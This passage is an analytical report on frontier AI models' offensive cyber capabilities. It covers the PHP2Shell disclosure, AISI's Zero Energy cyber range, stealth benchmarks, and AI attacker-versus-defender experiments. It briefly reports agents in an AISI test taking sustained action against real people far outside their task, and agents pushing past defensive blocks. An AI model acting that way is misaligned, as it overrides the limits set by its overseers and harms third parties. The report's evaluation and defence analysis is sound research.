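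Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the released product, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Irregular's browser case lacked this step. In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need access to the machine to use it.

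These results are hard to dismiss because browsers and operating systems have some of the strongest protections of any software, and Astra beat them in a few days without expert guidance. But the threshold requires "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes only these two in detail. The finding therefore depends partly on a judgement that Astra would also succeed against other targets, which seems reasonable.

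OpenAI's result is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's, which showed no success against fully hardened targets. One possible explanation is effort, since OpenAI let a team of agents work on a single browser for 41 hours. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened", or the hardest FrontierCyber targets may simply be tougher. If effort is the explanation, whether most hardened targets hold could depend partly on the attacker's budget, and a well-funded attacker could defeat them before a better model arrives. Running the Elite challenges again with a much larger budget would test this, but nobody has published such a test.

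OpenAI's published results show what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue, the company's special access for defensive work. The default product refuses more requests, so ordinary customers can't simply repeat these tests.

### PHP2Shell

The effect on defenders is clearest in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in how PHP manages memory and handles errors. Under the right conditions, they let someone run code on a server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a human developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit.

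Nobody had yet found a way to exploit the flaw. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking websites or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation now calls this delay a structural failure.

AI-assisted audits changed the priority. Earlier in 2026 the Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the Foundation doesn't credit that scan with making the danger clear. Calif, a security firm, began another audit on 30 July under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August it reported a way to take over a server through the flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, another security company, reported another route on 24 August.

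In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. For the flaw from 2024, this leaves out the human developer's role. The team had lacked proof that anyone could exploit that flaw, and the audits supplied it. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can help build exploits than that it can notice flaws people have missed. It is also a reason not to treat one AI scan as proof that software is free of flaws.

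The Foundation made the fix its top priority, with people eventually working around the clock, but still needed 71 days from Calif's report to the release on 21 October. Details had already leaked by then. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. The Foundation also says that Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the fix early, released it hours before everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study it. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes another leak, by a forum user who didn't know about the restrictions. The Foundation made its announcement a day earlier than planned.

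### What attackers did with it

The first recorded attempt came earlier still, on 17 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security staff, who found it in records from the company's decoy servers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. The early attacker may have found the flaw independently or learned of it through a leak from one of the organisations preparing the fix. The attempt doesn't prove that the attacker had a working exploit.

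The attempts soon numbered in the millions. But on 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had succeeded so far, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026; the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency).

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, as of 26 October, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, and the pace was still rising. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easy. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no public exploit that worked reliably on a default installation.

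Attackers had the fix to study, a huge number of targets and every reason to hurry. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the whole industry had spent the week directing its AI budgets at the flaws. Reliability seems to have been the main obstacle, because an exploit that works on one carefully prepared server may fail on the next. Trail of Bits, a security company that had audited PHP, overcame this. Its chief executive described an unpublished exploit that works on standard configurations under load and gives full control of the server. So a reliable exploit was possible within days, at least for experts who already knew PHP well. Safeguards on commercial models may also have slowed everyone else. If so, a similar week would go worse once equally capable models without safeguards are available.

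Web firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a server, also helped. CrowdSec's firewall had a rule against PHP2Shell 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix, and it blocked 17 attacking addresses before the flaws appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A rule this specific depends on defenders knowing about the flaw, so it would be less help against a zero-day that only the attacker knows. Some organisations used a cruder control and went offline. Greig counts hundreds of websites that did so, and Constantin reports that they included those of Japanese banks.

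The reassuring picture applies only to late October. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that the exploit was ravaging servers by 4 November, and Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited" on 19 November. There is still no agreement on how serious it was. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. A count of confirmed break-ins at real organisations would help settle this, but a count of attempts would not, because an attacker can send a million requests that all fail.

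### Whether discovery favours defenders

There is a good argument that AI discovery will help defenders more in the long run. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a product. The product's makers have the source code and can search it before release, and AI companies can give them early access to the best models. One fix also permanently protects every customer who installs it. The PHP audits support part of this argument, because Calif and OpenAI independently found the same underlying problem. This suggests that capable searchers tend to find the same flaws. If so, a defender who searches first can remove many of the flaws that an attacker would have found.

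Removing many flaws may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an attacker's model can find ten usable flaws in a product, and that defenders have a 90% chance of having fixed each one. The chance that at least one remains is about 65%. Finding flaws helps defenders decisively only when they find nearly everything the attacker can find, or when other controls make a single flaw less useful. New code also keeps adding flaws.

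Finding flaws is also now faster than checking and fixing them. Horne described a surge in Linux patches, and PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 21 October while working through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. AI helps them sort reports, but a person makes each decision and works on each patch. If the number of reports grows faster than the number of maintainers, real flaws will take longer to fix.

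Rushing a fix can also leave it incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that four weeks after the emergency release, PHP had to fix seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Even an organisation that had updated within minutes in October therefore had to update again.

Many will not have updated at all. Greig cites a count by VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, about 15%, showed versions that no longer receive official updates. Only 85,000 were on the latest releases available before the emergency. The count covers PHP visible online, and some of those servers may not have been vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

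Defenders can make those systems less safe by finding flaws in them. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts a system at greater risk if its owner never installs the fix. Keeping flaws secret isn't a good alternative if attackers with similar models will find them anyway, and the attempt on 17 October suggests that secrecy can fail before a patch is ready.

The advantage therefore probably depends on how updates reach the user. Browsers mostly update themselves, so a company that finds a flaw in its own browser can protect most users within days. Websites, industrial equipment and old servers depend on their owners to install updates, and those owners may be slow, short of money or no longer paying attention. AI discovery should make self-updating software safer fairly soon, but it may leave systems that rely on their owners with years of newly public flaws that nobody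 fixes.

A break-in on a server running an unsupported version of PHP would be weak evidence about standard defences, because a basic control was missing. A break-in between 17 and 21 October would be stronger evidence, because no official patch existed then and even the most diligent owner had to rely on whatever other defences stood between the web server and the rest of the network.

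## Breaking into whole simulated networks

An attacker who takes over a web server still has to cross the rest of the network, and tests on single programs can't show whether an AI agent could do that. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attack or defence. The most informative results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had finished its weakly defended range for the first time, in 3 of 10 runs. In December it reported that two newer models had beaten a hardened range in every run they completed.

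### How a range works as a test

Before it had ranges, AISI relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. But each challenge tests a single skill, whereas an intruder in a real network has to carry out dozens of steps on many machines, use what it learns on one to get into the next, and recover when something fails.

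The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview finished, simulates a company network. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI's designers laid out a 32-step route that includes exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and working out how an unfamiliar program behaves. AISI estimates that the route would take human experts 20 hours.

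The model works from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security-testing tools. A program called a scaffold runs each command the model writes and returns the output, and the model then chooses its next command. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and a run earns credit for each one it reaches. Without partial credit, a model that got stuck at step 3 would score the same as one that got stuck at step 31.

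Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. That is more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at the token limit. A failed run therefore shows only that the model couldn't finish within that limit, and an attacker may be willing to use more tokens.

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of this kind should include active defenders. RAND also saw one AI model save time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. Evaluators therefore need to restore a range to its original state between runs, or a later run may succeed partly because of an earlier one.

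### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In early 2026 AISI compared seven models on The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that control industrial equipment. None of the seven finished The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished it in April, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all 10. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, which is more than half of the 32.

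When a task has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing them all. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will complete all 32 steps in about 30% of runs, while one that succeeds 98.4% of the time will do so in about 60%. This is only a rough estimate, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often try again. But it suggests that a model that rarely finishes a range may be quite close to one that usually does.

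Within a few months, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate had still been 30%, the chance of six or more successes would have been only about 5%, so the improvement was probably real. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The original version had got stuck there on ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

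OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. The news site gentic.news reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI later reported 3 of 10. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed in two or fewer of ten attempts about 38% of the time. Ten runs are enough to show that a model can finish a range, but too few to rank two models with similar success rates.

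AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped to review the design. The team also used threat modelling, working out how an attacker might get in and designing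 the network to prevent it.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy's defences. Windows networks usually manage accounts and permissions through Microsoft's Active Directory. Zero Energy has three separate installations, for its corporate, management and research divisions, so an administrator in one is not automatically an administrator in the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their login details off ordinary machines. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, staff log in through a single sign-on service, and endpoint protection runs automatically. This is a fair sample of standard defences, and many real companies have fewer.

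The biggest change from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is that nobody planted a way in. A planted route guarantees that a solution exists, and a designer has chosen every weakness along it. AISI didn't know whether Zero Energy had any route. AISI aimed to test whether models could "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a network with no planted route (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

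The models started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no login details for the network. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone and gave them no hints. To prove they had control, they had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the zone's built-in administrator account.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
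|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault in the test infrastructure. The figures that made headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the five hours spent attacking the network with the five months AISI had needed to build it. A much better comparison would be with a team of human experts attacking the same network.

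Attackers with small budgets could afford the median costs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median, a small professional group in RAND's OC2 class could pay for about 60 attempts with $10,000, and a hobbyist could pay for almost six with $1,000. But these costs cover only the use of the model, and neither attacker could simply buy access to a version without safeguards.

AISI says Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failure is limited evidence of what it can do. A jump from no successes to all successes also doesn't measure how much better the newer models are, because a modest gain at one difficult step could produce it. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

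AISI seems to have found the models' methods as striking as their success rate. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. Many defences rely on recognising or blocking known techniques, so they may be weaker against an attacker that can work out new ones for the specific network it is attacking.

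AISI had expected otherwise. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### What twelve successes in twelve runs can establish

Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra has some fixed chance *p* of success each time it attacks Zero Energy, and that the runs are independent. The chance of twelve successes in a row is then *p* to the power 12. If *p* were 50%, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries, so 50% is far too low to be believable. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives is

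0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

The success rate on this network is therefore above about 78%, with 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded eleven times, the lower bound is about 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. An attacker trying to get into Zero Energy under the conditions of the test could rely on either model.

Most readers will want to know what share of well-defended networks the models could beat, rather than how they do on Zero Energy in particular. For that question, AISI's sample size is one, not twelve, because it tested only one network. With one success in one trial, the same formula gives 0.05^(1/1), or 5%. So even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all networks with similar defences, the result would be compatible with the model beating only one in twenty of them.

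All twelve runs could also depend on the same weakness, in which case repairing it might make all twelve fail. AISI could check this by closing every route the models found and running the test again. If the models kept finding new routes after several rounds of repairs, it would be much harder to argue that Zero Energy was unusually vulnerable by chance. Attacking twelve networks from different designers once each would show far more about organisations in general than attacking one network twelve times. At $168 a run, most of the expense would come from building the networks.

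### Where the test was easier than a real attack

A mistake in setting up the range gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They were supposed to start outside the company's protected systems and first break into its outward-facing machines. According to the technical report, as quoted by Zorz, a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an intruder who has already gained a foothold.

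Zero Energy therefore can't show whether the models would have got through the company's outer defences, where most ordinary intrusions have to start. It is still good evidence about crossing a network from the inside. Many attackers get a foothold by other means, such as a stolen password, so the inner defences often have to stop them alone. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately by giving the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

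AISI also had to leave out Credential Guard, an important Windows protection that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer, where an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't easily read them. It belongs to a group of features that didn't work well inside the simulation, so AISI turned them all off. Intruders often move between machines by stealing login secrets, so Credential Guard might have closed some routes. It is hard to tell how much this mattered without knowing which routes the models took.

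The software was also missing at least two months of updates, because its patches dated from before September 2026 and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A diligent company would have installed at least some of those updates. The models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look up flaws published in the meantime, which partly makes up for the missing updates.

Endpoint protection ran automatically on the network, but no person or AI system was there to read its alerts or respond to an attack. The result therefore provides no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection or continue an attack after defenders responded. The next round of experiments needs to include defenders to test this.

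AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. Thesis9 cites OpenAI's statement to The Guardian that AISI had a pre-release version, and that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The results are most relevant to attackers who get around those safeguards or later obtain an equally capable open-weight model.

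The goal was also narrow. A criminal group would have to find the valuable data, copy it out of the network and perhaps encrypt the originals, and any of these steps might expose the group. But an administrator's control over the research systems would make most of that work much easier, so the narrow goal seems a less serious limitation than the absence of defenders.

### Where it was harder

Some features of the test worked against the models. AISI used to give models internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains why AISI became more cautious. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their access to take sustained action against real people, far outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and started to monitor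 runs in real time.

The models also worked without human help. An experienced attacker might notice that an agent was wasting hours on a dead end, or know from past intrusions where to look first. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help such a person. It says that human guidance, a better scaffold or a bigger budget could all improve the results.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search. But it also has no real users to trick and far fewer neglected old machines to exploit. It has no cloud services either, which AISI notes is unusual today because most organisations depend on outside companies to check logins and run part of their security. The result may therefore overstate or understate how well the models would do against a real company network.

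AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities, because they can do at least what they did in the test and probably more. But the findings don't set a minimum for the models' success rate against real companies, which could be well below 78% if a team noticed the intrusion and cut off the agent's machine, or if the outer defences had no faulty router.

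AISI also says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical". OpenAI's evidence came mostly from exploits for a browser and an operating system. Zero Energy is relevant to the framework's other condition, a novel end-to-end attack carried out with only a broad goal. The models had only a broad goal, and the evidence that the attack was novel is strong. The evidence that it was end-to-end is weaker, because the setup error let the models skip the beginning of the attack and the test stopped once they had administrative control.

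The stricter standard is an OC2 attacker who succeeds more than once in twenty attempts while staff are watching. Zero Energy meets the requirements for cost, time and success rate by a wide margin, but it doesn't meet the others, because the attackers had a head start, nobody was watching, and there was only one target.

### How the NCSC read the result

The NCSC responded the same day, 1 December, in a post by Peter Haigh. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the post as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". But the NCSC warned against taking it as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

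In its one new estimate, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. Its probability scale defines "likely" as 55–75%, but doesn't include "possible", and "perhaps" adds a further hedge. The agency also doesn't give the proportion, which could be 1% of networks or half of them.

According to the NCSC, the networks most at risk are those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic controls, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard used for essential services. The NCSC's use of the word "particularly" does not rule out breaches at some organisations that do meet the standards. Such breaches would be a real defeat of standard defences, but the agency gives no separate estimate for them, even though that is the number a well-run company most needs.

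The NCSC acknowledges that most of its advice is familiar, and much of it matches what the Five Eyes agencies recommended in June. More specifically, it advises organisations to assume that an attacker may already be inside any old internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, until they replace or remove it. It also advises them to use passkeys (logins tied to a device instead of a typed password) wherever they can.

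The biggest change is that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". This is a stricter standard defence, and it could make it harder to test whether AI defeats standard defences, because a company that still hadn't installed a patch on the third day, when AI broke in, would no longer count as having followed the guidance. The agency also says that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and it expects comparable abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027.

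For now, the NCSC is reassured mainly because defenders could probably detect attacks like these. The timings from Zero Energy give this some support. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and an agent that experiments on internal services for that long is likely to leave a lot of unusual activity in the logs. Staff who noticed it within the first few hours would have had time to disconnect the machine it was working from. But if nobody read the alerts until Monday morning, an agent that started on Friday evening would usually have finished by Saturday lunchtime.

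## Avoiding detection and outpacing human defenders

Zero Energy had no security team watching it, a long-standing gap in testing. In the February talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests. A few experiments from 2026 do measure how well AI agents stay hidden, or put a defender in the network with them.

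### From signal to containment

Detection starts with signals, such as a login at an odd hour or a laptop contacting a server it has never used before. When monitoring software raises an alert about a signal, someone has to triage it, which means deciding whether the threat is real and how urgent it is. If it is real, defenders contain it, for example by locking an account.

Triage is hard because harmless events vastly outnumber hostile ones. A company's systems might log ten million events a day (all the figures here are invented). If its software wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, staff get 100 false alerts a day, which take almost 17 hours to check at ten minutes each. An intruder might add only five alerts to that total. Making the software less sensitive could cut the false alerts to ten, but it might also remove the intruder's five.

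A fast, noisy attack is easy to notice but may be over before anyone has finished triage, so a company needs containment that works within minutes, including at weekends. A slow, quiet attack leaves plenty of time to respond, but staff may never connect a strange login in March with a strange file transfer in May. To catch it, the company needs logs that go back months and a person or automated tool that searches them for connections.

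AI could help attackers outpace defenders or avoid detection. An agent can work through the night without a break, and it costs almost nothing while it waits, whereas a team of human hackers has to be paid. But moving faster makes an attack easier to detect, so attackers mostly have to choose between speed and stealth.

### How small risks add up

Each step of an attack gives defenders another chance to catch it. If an attack has *n* steps, and defenders have a chance *p* of catching and stopping it at each one, then an attacker who would otherwise complete every step succeeds with probability

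(1 − *p*)^*n*.

On the 32-step route of The Last Ones, a 5% risk of being caught at each step leaves the attacker with about a 19% chance of success, and a 1% risk leaves about 72%. Defenders need *p*, the risk at each step, to be about 9% to limit the attacker to one success in twenty, the threshold proposed earlier for standard defences. This is fairly encouraging, because defenders can miss more than nine in ten of the attacker's actions and still stop most attacks.

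A 19% success rate is less encouraging if the attacker has many targets. A criminal group that attacks 20 independent targets at that rate gets into at least one about 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk of detection, which is never quite true. If 31 steps carry a 2% risk and one carries a 98% risk, the average is still 5%, but the attacker's chance of going undetected falls from 19% to about 1%. For any given average, uneven risks lower that chance. This is a good reason to use decoys, since touching one can be far riskier than any other step.

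The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. They aren't, and this usually helps the attacker. Whether defenders catch step 20 depends largely on the same things as whether they caught step 19, especially whether anyone reads the alerts. If half of all companies caught 10% of steps and the other half caught none, the average risk per step would still be 5%, but the attacker's average success rate would rise to 52%. The success rate would be about 3% in the first group and 100% in the second, so an average across all organisations would be a very poor guide to any one of them.

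Targets aren't independent either. Many companies buy the same detection software, so an agent that gets past it once may get past it everywhere. If an attack either worked on all 20 targets or failed on all of them, the group's chance of getting into at least one would be 19%, not 99%, but success would get it into all of them. But the first victim to notice the attack can warn the rest.

### How well agents stay hidden

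The most direct comparison of recent models comes from Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra was much better than Sol at attacking but hardly any better at evading detection. This suggests that the two skills don't necessarily improve together, although Irregular doesn't describe the evasion tasks or say how many there were.

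The last three rows of the table come from a suite of 22 challenges, of which Astra solved 20 at least once. It never failed in the two categories other than evasion, so both of the challenges it couldn't solve must have been evasion tasks. There must also have been at least five evasion tasks, because with only four, two zeros would have limited the average to 50%, and Astra scored 52%. That score averages two tasks that Astra never solved with others that it solved at least sometimes, so it doesn't mean that Astra escapes detection about half the time. If there were only five or six evasion tasks, a model that also solved those two every time would score more than 30 points higher, so evasion could improve quite suddenly.

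*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested whether agents are careful without being asked to be. It gave eight models 14 small web-hacking tasks, each with a careful solution and a careless one. Of 771 runs, 68% solved the task, but only 44% solved it without a mistake that might have exposed the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving the task without such a mistake in 54% of its runs, while Sol did so in 35%.

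Models that were better at hacking were often more careless. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, solved the most tasks, but 36% of all its runs were careless successes, compared with 6% for Trinity Large, which solved fewer than half of its tasks.

These results show how the models behave by default more than what they can do, since an attacker would presumably ask for caution. The tests also used no detection software. Instead, three of the tested models read a record of each run and voted on whether it was stealthy. Some of what these judges counted as failures, such as altering a customer's data, would matter more to a professional tester than to a thief. So the 54% figure doesn't measure how often the models would evade detection, and a real monitoring team might do better or worse than the judges.

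Dawson and Wood closely read eight careless but successful attacks and found agents that treated a defensive block as one more obstacle, where a skilled human might have taken it as a warning. One agent kept testing after it had already achieved its goal. These habits may be harder to fix with an instruction, and they help defenders because every unnecessary action adds a step to the attack.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

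A more realistic test puts a defender in the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a network of six machines, the attacker captured all six targets unopposed, four when a defender guarded a single machine, and none when a defender could control every machine. On a network of 30 machines, it captured 20 of 30 targets unopposed, 18 to 21 when a defender guarded a single machine, and none when a defender could control every machine. The defender that could control every machine cost $1.31 to $6.41 per one-hour session.

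The defenders got those zeros mostly by preparing the network before there was much to detect. On the larger network, they blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. At a real company, staff and customers might have lost access too, but the score counted only what the attacker captured. One defender locked itself out of the machine it was guarding. The experiment is good evidence that an AI defender can shut out an intruder, but it leaves open whether it can do so while the business keeps running.

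In *Synthetic APTs*, a longer study by an overlapping team, Opus 4.6 imitated five state hacking groups on two ranges (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026). The enterprise range had about 20 machines and few internal barriers. The military range had about 15, divided between two organisations with strict network separation. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model designed to run on a customer's own computers. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. Each row of the table covers five attacks.

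| Range | Defender | Machines lost per attack | Attacks noticed | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 2–8 (average 4.6) | 4 of 5 | 21 minutes to 2 hours |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 6–12 (average 9.8) | 3 of 5 | 8 minutes to 2 hours |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 10 to 90 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 in four attacks, 2 in one | 1 of 5 | 16 minutes |

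The study classes all ten enterprise attacks as compromises and all ten military ones as defended or stalemates, but two cases make that split less clear. The study defines a compromise as control of the whole Windows domain or of at least three machines, yet one enterprise attack took only two firewalls. It also counts a military attack that took two machines as a successful defence, because the breach came after the defender's session had ended.

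Noticing the attack made surprisingly little difference. The defender that raised the alarm fastest, after 8 minutes, went on to lose all 12 machines, including its own. (In three of the four military attacks that alias2-mini didn't notice, there was no detection time to record, for instance because the attacker found no way in. The text counts three attacks as never detected, while the study's own table lists four.)

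Work done before the attack helped most. On the enterprise range, the best defenders had changed the default passwords on their security tools, and attackers exploited those passwords wherever defenders had left them unchanged. On the military range, network separation kept nearly every attacker at the edge of the network. Both are standard controls, so the enterprise results mainly show what happens when a control is missing, and the military results are mildly good news for organisations that have such controls in place.

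This result is only mildly reassuring, because the attackers may have needed more time. In the team's earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker took about 48 hours to take over the military range, compared with 4 hours for the enterprise one, so a five-and-a-half-hour attack on it would probably have failed even with no defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that extra time wouldn't have changed the result, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating old ones. That may well be true of Opus 4.6, but it completed on average only half the steps on The Last Ones, and the Astra models might not have run out of approaches.

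Most of the authors have a commercial interest in the outcome because they work for Alias Robotics, which makes and sells alias2-mini, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied both networks. The paper declares no competing interests. It concludes that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6, but it also openly reports that alias2-mini lost more than twice as many machines on the enterprise range, a difference that would matter to a buyer.

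None of these defenders was human, which matters most for timing. In one enterprise attack, which the defender never noticed, the attacker controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes. A human team that meets OpenAI's targets can take an hour to respond after its system detects a problem, so to respond before then it would have needed to detect the attack in the first 24 minutes. The AI defenders noticed only two of the ten enterprise attacks that early. Human analysts might recognise subtler signs, but they would still have to do so early enough to respond.

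### Whether AI favours the attacker in a live network

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026) that attackers will, for now, gain more from AI agents than defenders will. Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets clear feedback because an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such feedback. Defenders often lack this feedback, since a period without incidents may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

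Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

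The experiments support his point about mistakes. Besides the defenders that locked themselves out, one in the June study caused five incidents itself by hardening systems too aggressively, and another left a readable password where the attacker could find it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) measured the trade-off across 134 simulated attacks. The automated responder that best limited the attacker's gains also had the highest defence costs, and a variant with lower defence costs got the best overall score.

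Chismon's argument seems weaker on the attacker's side. A failed step does hurt an attacker if it sets off an alarm, and in Dawson and Wood's tests more than a third of the successful runs contained a mistake that might have done so. An attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked but often can't tell whether anyone noticed, which is much the same problem that Chismon describes for defenders.

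The usual reply to Chismon is that defenders know their own network and can prepare it before an attack. The experiments with central defenders support this, but under conditions that favoured them. Those defenders had administrators' passwords and a full description of the network, which many companies would struggle to produce. On the professional ranges, they also had a half-hour head start. A real defender may switch on its agent when the intruder is already inside, and Balassone and colleagues didn't test that case.

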